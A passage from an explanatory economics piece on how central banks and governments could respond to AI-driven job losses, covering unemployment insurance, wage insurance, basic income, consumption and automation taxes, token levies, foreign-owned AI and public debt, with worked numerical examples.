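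Suppose a collapse of the AI boom reduced demand by 0.9% of GDP, as in the earlier estimate based on Economic Policy Institute figures. If households spent 40 cents of each dollar the government gave them, it would have to pay out about $700 billion, or $2,600 for each American adult, to replace the lost demand.

Payments funded with newly created money still have a cost, because the money ends up as bank reserves, on which the Fed pays interest once its rate is above zero. This funding differs from ordinary borrowing mainly in the promise never to withdraw the money, which should raise expected inflation. That is useful in a slump, but it could make inflation hard to control afterwards. The Fed has no authority to send payments to households, so Congress would have to decide who got them, as with any other fiscal policy.

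### Losses in some occupations and regions

All of these tools work on total spending, while AI may destroy jobs in only a few occupations. Suppose a tenth of workers are in occupations that AI can largely take over, and 14% of them are unemployed. If unemployment among everyone else is 3%, the national rate is 4.1%, almost the same as in November 2026, so a central bank looking at the average would see no slump.

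If a central bank cut its rate to help the displaced workers, firms would also try to hire more nurses, electricians and other workers who were already scarce. Those workers' wages and the prices of their services would rise long before the laid-off office workers all found jobs. Cook warns that unemployment in an AI boom may not mean the economy has spare capacity. Lower rates might then raise inflation without doing much for the unemployed.

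Lower interest rates may also do little for the regions that lose jobs. They stimulate house building and car sales, which may take place far from the cities where AI has replaced office staff. People can move, but homeowners in a declining city may not be able to sell for enough to buy elsewhere. The ECB faces this problem across countries because it sets one rate for the whole euro area, where some economies may gain from AI much sooner than others.

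However, central banks have been too quick to blame unemployment on mismatched skills before. In 2010 Narayana Kocherlakota, then president of the Minneapolis Fed, argued that mismatched skills caused much of America's high unemployment, and that the Fed could not turn construction workers into manufacturing workers. He later changed his mind and supported more stimulus. Once demand was strong enough, most of the people who had seemed unemployable found work. Unemployment eventually fell from about 10% to 3.5%, and inflation stayed low until the pandemic.

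Wages and job openings can help show whether unemployment comes from obsolete skills or weak spending. If AI has made some skills obsolete while demand is strong, employers in other occupations should have many vacancies and be raising pay quickly. If vacancies are scarce and pay growth is slowing almost everywhere, spending is too weak and lower rates should help. An AI slump could combine both problems, and rate cuts would then get only some people back to work. Cook thinks education and workforce policies could help displaced workers in a more targeted way.

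## How governments could tax, spend and share the gains

Governments can send money to the people whose incomes AI reduces, which central banks can't do with interest rates. Targeting the money this way also does more to raise total spending. If a government takes $100 in tax from shareholders who would have spent $40 of it, and gives it to a laid-off worker who spends $90, total spending rises by $50 without extra borrowing.

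In Citrini's scenario, AI shifts 10% of GDP from workers to owners. To reverse that through taxes, the US government would need to raise an extra 10% of GDP, which is more than its entire personal income tax raises today (about 8%).

With inflation almost twice the Fed's target in late 2026, large new payments would mostly push up prices. Governments could still prepare support that starts only when jobs and spending fall.

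### Help that starts without a new law

When people lose their jobs, they pay less income tax and claim unemployment benefits, which supports spending before politicians agree on any new measures. Economists call these taxes and benefits automatic stabilisers.

American stabilisers are poorly suited to job losses caused by AI. State unemployment insurance depends on a person's recent earnings, so a graduate who has never had a job usually gets nothing. Most self-employed people don't qualify either. Congress covered them during the pandemic but let the programme expire in September 2021. Most states stop paying after 26 weeks or sooner, which is a short time to learn a new occupation. Food benefits also have a time limit for most adults without young children, unless they work or train.

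States also cap unemployment benefits, so well-paid office workers lose most of their income even if they qualify. California's cap has long been $450 a week, about 13% of what Citrini's product manager earned. The gap for graduates may be the most urgent, because AI's effect on jobs has so far shown most clearly among people aged 22 to 25.

Gita Gopinath, then the International Monetary Fund's second-highest official, warned in May 2024 that AI could turn an ordinary downturn into a deep and lasting one. Her speech, *Crisis Amplifier?*, describes how profitable firms automate during good times but keep workers they no longer need. In a recession, they cut costs by laying off those workers at about the same time. Gopinath cited research finding that nearly 90% of US job losses from automation since the mid-1980s had come in the first year of a recession.

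Other countries may not follow the American pattern. A 2017 study of 71 recessions in 17 countries, by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, found that jobs had not recovered more slowly in industries with many routine tasks. But AI could affect more kinds of work than earlier automation did. Gopinath estimated that 30% of jobs in rich countries were at risk of replacement.

Gopinath recommended broader and more generous unemployment insurance that workers could keep when they changed jobs. Another recommendation was wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. The United States once had a small scheme like this for older workers who lost jobs to foreign competition, but Congress let it close to new applicants in 2022.

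Governments could also make extra payments automatic. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending money to households whenever the three-month average unemployment rate rose half a point above its low of the previous year. This would avoid the political delay in Citrini's scenario, but it could miss gradual job losses concentrated in a small group of workers. In the earlier example, 14% unemployment among a tenth of workers added only 1.1 points to the national rate. Spread over three years, that rise would be less than 0.4 points a year, too slow to trigger the payments. A trigger based on long-term unemployment, or on the share of adults with a job, might work better.

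### A shrinking tax base

AI could reduce tax revenue just as more people need help. Suppose a government taxes labour income at 30% and capital income at 15%, and workers receive 60% of national income while owners of capital receive the rest. Revenue is then 24% of national income. If 10% of national income moves from workers to owners, revenue falls to 22.5%.

The economy would have to grow by an extra 6.7% to bring revenue back to its old level. A strong AI boom could add that much within a few years. In a slump, though, the government would lose revenue from falling incomes as well. It might also have to wait for revenue from rising share prices, because investors usually pay tax on those gains only when they sell.

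Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate how much a government could raise from labour taxes as the labour share falls. In their model, the highest possible revenue, as a share of output, is:

highest revenue = L / (1 + eL)

Suppose a 1% rise in after-tax pay increases hours worked by about 0.5%. Labour taxes could then raise at most 46% of output when the labour share (the share of output paid to workers) is 60%, 26% when it is 30%, and less than 10% when it is 10%. US taxes of all kinds raise about 25% of GDP. With a labour share of 30%, labour taxes could barely raise that much, and the tax rate would have to be about 83%.

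Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to become the main source of revenue if AI displaces a lot of labour. Owners pay a consumption tax when they spend their profits, and a constant rate does not reduce the reward for saving. Raising all US tax revenue this way would require a rate of about 37.5%.

Poorer households spend a larger share of their income, so a consumption tax alone would take a larger share of it. Korinek and Lockwood combine the tax with an equal payment to everyone. Suppose one household spends $20,000 a year and another spends $200,000. A 25% tax takes $5,000 from the first and $50,000 from the second. If the government divides the money equally, each receives $27,500, so the first household gains $22,500 overall and the second loses $22,500.

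The model leaves out recessions, when a consumption tax could be harmful. Owners who save their profits can put off paying the tax for years. This helps when an economy needs more investment, but in a demand slump people are already trying to save too much. Japan's sales tax rises show the danger of taxing shoppers when spending is weak, so a government would do better to introduce the tax during a boom or pay the money out first.

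A consumption tax would also raise little if AI systems reinvested most of what they produced. For this distant scenario, Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing AI capital directly, though taxing more today leaves less capital to grow. In their simplest case, the best annual tax rate on that capital equals the rate at which people discount the future. Korinek and Lockwood put this rate at about 4%.

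Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, compares such a reform to the introduction of modern income tax in the early twentieth century and of value added tax (VAT) later. Governments sometimes made those changes late.

### What each policy would do

Policies that support spending do not necessarily discourage automation, and policies that discourage automation may also slow growth:

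| Policy | Spending in a slump | Incentive to automate | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | Helps people who find new work | Little change | Speeds up the return to work |
| Retraining | Small effect at first | Little change | Helps if it leads to jobs |
| Basic income | Large effect, at a high cost | No direct change | Some people may work less |
| Public ownership stakes | Depends on dividends | Little change | Little effect |
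| Tax on profits | Depends on use of the revenue | None if investment costs are deductible | Can discourage investment if they are not |
| Tax on automation | Depends on use of the revenue | Falls | Slows productivity gains |
| Tax on households' AI use | Falls unless the money goes back | Little change | Little effect |

**Wage insurance and retraining** can reduce the harm from layoffs without making layoffs rarer. In the worked example from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, workers recover 30% of their lost pay and firms automate 66.5% of their tasks, although their joint profit would be highest at 35%. If workers recovered 60%, firms would automate slightly more, 68%, because each layoff would reduce their sales by less. But the rate that maximizes joint profit would rise to 50%, so the gap between the two rates would shrink from 31.5 to 18 percentage points.

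Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that the old American wage insurance scheme helped people return to work sooner and paid for itself. Retraining has a more mixed record. It has worked best when it prepared people for jobs in industries that were hiring, but with AI improving quickly, it is hard to predict which jobs those will be.

A **basic income**, an equal payment to everyone, reaches graduates and the self-employed, whom unemployment insurance misses, but it costs far more. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or more than 10% of GDP. In a three-year American trial that paid low-income people the same amount, recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than a comparison group.

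In the layoff model, a basic income supports firms' sales without changing how much they automate. It could widen the gap if higher sales attracted new competitors.

A government could buy shares in AI companies or help households own them. Korinek and Lockwood see this as insurance, because the shares would pay most if AI moved a lot of income to owners. But if AI disappointed investors, the shares would lose value just as the economy needed support.

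The US has taken small steps in this direction. Under a 2025 act, the government puts $1,000 into an account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and the money goes into funds that hold US shares. The government also took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel that year. Replacing wages would require a much larger stake. Even if a public fund owned $4 trillion of shares, a tenth of what American households own, and paid out 4% a year, each adult would get only about $600 a year.

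Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has supported a related idea called "Universal Basic Compute", according to Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone "universal high income"*. People would receive a share of AI computing power, which they could use or sell. The share would lose value if computing became very cheap, so it is an uncertain substitute for a salary.

Firms could also share profits with their own employees, but this would hardly change how much they automate. If every firm in the worked example gave its workers half its profits, the automation rate would fall only from 66.5% to 65.5%. In the model, no firm would share profits voluntarily, because it would bear the full cost while its rivals received most of the extra sales.

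**Taxes on profits.** In the layoff model, a tax on profits doesn't change how much firms automate, because a firm that keeps 80% of its profit still does best by making that profit as large as possible. This assumes firms can deduct all their costs. If they can't deduct the full cost of machines, the tax discourages investment.

Korinek and Lockwood would put high taxes only on profits beyond what investors need to justify investing. AI companies with little competition may earn a lot of such profits. But a firm's high profits may instead be its reward for a risky bet that most others lost, and a tax office can't easily tell the difference.

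Gopinath wanted governments to start by examining tax rules that already favour machines. IMF research had found that the United States, Germany and several other countries put lower taxes on equipment and software that replace workers than on kinds that complement them. In 2025 Congress permanently allowed firms to deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the year they buy it. Firms can deduct wages immediately too, but only wages carry payroll tax. A firm that borrows to buy a machine may also be able to deduct the interest, which can turn the tax on the machine into a subsidy.

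### Should governments tax automation?

The remedy that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prefer is a tax that charges each firm for the sales its layoffs cost its rivals. If each automated task costs the sector ℓ in sales and there are N firms, the tax per task is:

tax = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

In the worked example, the tax is 0.315 per automated task, which raises the cost of using AI for a task from 0.30 to 0.615. Each firm then automates 35% of its tasks, the share that maximizes the firms' joint profit. The government could spend the revenue on retraining. If this helped displaced workers recover more of their income, ℓ would fall, and the tax could fall too.

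Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that, of the six policies they compare, only this tax can fully correct the problem. Their model assumes that firms produce the same amount however much they automate. In a real economy, the tax could also delay cheaper goods and better services.

The right tax rate would be hard to find because it depends on how much of their income displaced workers recover. If they moved into better-paid jobs, the government should subsidise automation instead of taxing it. If the tax were more than twice the right rate, firms' joint profit would be lower than with no tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that firms might move their automation abroad, so countries might have to act together or charge for it at the border.

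A tax office would also have to decide what counts as automation. Layoffs can show that a firm has replaced ten clerks with AI, but a new firm that uses AI from the start has no layoffs to count. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll and purchasing records, which would give an approximate answer at best.

Korinek and Lockwood oppose relying on taxes on robots or computing hardware while people still consume most of what the economy produces, because such taxes discourage productive investment. They would instead tax the AI services that households buy and exempt business use. That would raise money but do nothing to stop firms from replacing staff with AI. They see a case for steering innovation towards tools that complement workers, as long as human labour still has substantial value.

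Several American proposals would tax AI use more broadly. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, lists these among others:

- Mark Cuban, an investor, suggested a federal charge on AI providers for each token, the small unit of text that language models process.
- Mallory McMorrow, who ran for the Senate in Michigan, wanted a token tax to pay for a fund for workers.
- Gabriel Weinberg, who runs the search engine DuckDuckGo, proposed a 10% surcharge on what customers pay for tokens, with the money reserved for displaced workers.
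- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, raised the idea of a 3% levy on revenue from AI models.

Unlike the tax in the layoff model, these taxes fall on all AI use, whether it replaces workers or helps them. They would apply to AI that helps a nurse write up notes just as they would to AI that runs a call centre without staff.

A fixed charge per token would also go out of date quickly. Providers decide how their systems divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without changing the service. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given level of performance was falling 13-fold a year. If the price fell that fast, a charge that started at 10% of the price would be 130% of it a year later. A percentage tax like Weinberg's avoids this problem. Critics also argue that a tax on American providers would send customers to foreign ones.

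### When foreigners own the AI

A country that imports its AI faces a harder problem, because much of the profit may go abroad before the government can tax it. Wossnig simulates such a country, with Britain in mind, following 2,000 households as robots and AI take over tasks. In the model, foreign AI companies charge well above their costs, and British firms pay this surplus as a licence fee worth about 13% of national output. The firms deduct the fee from their taxable profits, so corporate tax raises almost nothing from it.

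The foreign owners use the money to buy British companies. With no tax on AI or robots, they end up owning about 69% of the country's capital:

| Policy | Revenue, share of output | Capital owned abroad |
|---|---|---|
| No tax on AI or robots | 0.0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |
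| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2% | 48% |

A robot tax is easy to collect because the machines stay in the country, but it doesn't cover the licence fee for the AI. A levy on AI revenue covers that fee wherever the servers are. The United States, where many AI owners live, can tax the profits through ordinary taxes on wealth, dividends and capital gains. In the simulation, the bigger problem there is inequality among Americans.

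The labour share depends mainly on how many new tasks automation creates for people, settling at about 40% if there are none and about 60% in a balanced case. In the worst case, unemployment approaches half the workforce. With moderate job losses and enough new tasks, unemployment rises further at first and then settles between 10% and 20%. Income tax alone pays for unemployment benefits with little left over, while taxes on the AI surplus leave the government with substantial savings.

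These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Wossnig chose the size of the surplus, which the leading AI companies do not yet earn. If their owners took the money home as goods instead of buying British assets, they would own much less of the country, but British investment and output would be lower.

Taxing the surplus could also reduce output. In a version of the model where AI companies supply less when taxes cut their profits, output is about a fifth lower than without the taxes, although revenue as a share of output hardly changes. Wossnig treats this effect as illustrative too, but if it were that large, the taxes would cost the economy far more than they raised.

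Output in the simulation is always at potential, even when half the workforce is unemployed. It can therefore show which taxes would pay for support, but not whether that support would prevent a demand slump.

### Can AI growth shrink public debt?

Governments that want to spend more in a slump may already owe a lot. The burden of that debt depends on nominal GDP, because tax revenue comes from money incomes. Suppose debt is 120% of GDP, close to the US level counting bonds held by government funds, and interest and new borrowing increase the debt by 4% a year. If nominal GDP also grows by 4%, the ratio stays at 120%. If nominal GDP doesn't grow, the ratio reaches 124.8% after one year and 146% after five. The actual increase would probably be larger, because a shortfall in tax revenue would add to borrowing.

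Faster growth would instead lower the ratio of debt to GDP. If nominal GDP grew by 6% a year while debt still grew by 4%, the ratio would fall from 120% to about 99% in ten years. Jim Reid, an economist at Deutsche Bank, describes growth easing the debt burden as the hopeful view in Rogelberg (2026), *AI's productivity gains are years away*. But he also warns that a rise in long-term interest rates could make debts unsustainable, and he expects AI to push inflation up in the short and medium term.

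Faster growth would probably raise interest rates. In the model of Eggertsson and colleagues, each extra percentage point of growth raises r* by about 1.4 points, so two extra points would raise it by 2.8. Once the government had replaced its old bonds with new ones at the higher rate, debt would grow by 6.8% a year and GDP by 6%, so the debt-to-GDP ratio would start to rise again. The old bonds would hold down interest costs for some years, and higher tax revenue would reduce borrowing. AI growth could therefore help, but relying on it alone would be a large risk.

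Deflation can cancel the benefit of economic growth for public debt. If output grows by 5% and prices fall by 5%, nominal GDP hardly changes, and the debt ratio rises as it would in a stagnant economy. Fortune (2025) reported that Elon Musk said only AI and robotics can solve America's debt problem, but that he also expects them to cause "significant deflation". That deflation would make the debt harder to repay unless nominal incomes kept growing.

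High debt is also a weaker argument against spending in a slump than it seems, because the spending can raise GDP enough to lower the debt ratio. Suppose debt is 120% of GDP, the government borrows another 1% of GDP to spend, and GDP rises by the same amount. The ratio falls to 121/101, or 119.8%. The improvement would disappear if GDP fell back once the spending stopped, but cutting spending in a slump could also raise the ratio by shrinking GDP.

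### Musk's universal high income

Musk has also offered a remedy for deflation. In April 2026 he called for a "universal HIGH INCOME", paid by federal cheque, as the best response to unemployment caused by AI. He argued that it would not cause inflation because AI and robots would increase output much faster than the money supply (cash and bank deposits). That month he also said that "you must issue dollars to people or there will be massive disinflation" (discussed in Dramé's *What Would Henry George Say?*, 2026). He seems to mean deflation, which Fortune (2026) says he expects when output outgrows money. Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) agrees that AI will push prices down but rejects the universal high income.

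Prices have to fall if output grows and total spending doesn't, but the government doesn't necessarily have to hand out money to prevent that. A central bank can usually raise spending by cutting interest rates, which leads banks to lend more and create new deposits. Payments to households become much more useful when rates are near zero, or when the people who need money can't borrow.

Whether a high income would cause inflation depends on its size. The US money supply is more than $22 trillion. If output grew by 5% a year and the Fed wanted 2% inflation, the money supply could grow by about 7% a year, assuming people kept spending money at the same pace. That would provide roughly $1.5 trillion a year for the payments, or $5,700 for each adult, but only if banks created no new money themselves.

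Paying each adult $60,000 a year would cost about $16 trillion, more than half of GDP. If the government created new money to cover all of it, the money supply would grow by over 70% in the first year, and output would have to grow almost as fast to prevent high inflation. Taxes would therefore have to cover most of the cost, as with any other transfer. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, Widerquist calls Musk's prediction about inflation possible but naive, which seems fair.

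At today's level of output, the "universal high income" that Elon Musk backs would require either enormous taxes or very high inflation. Sanjeev Sanyal, an Indian economist and former government adviser, said the plan would bankrupt any government that tried it, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*. That is too strong as a general rule, because a much richer economy could afford much larger payments.
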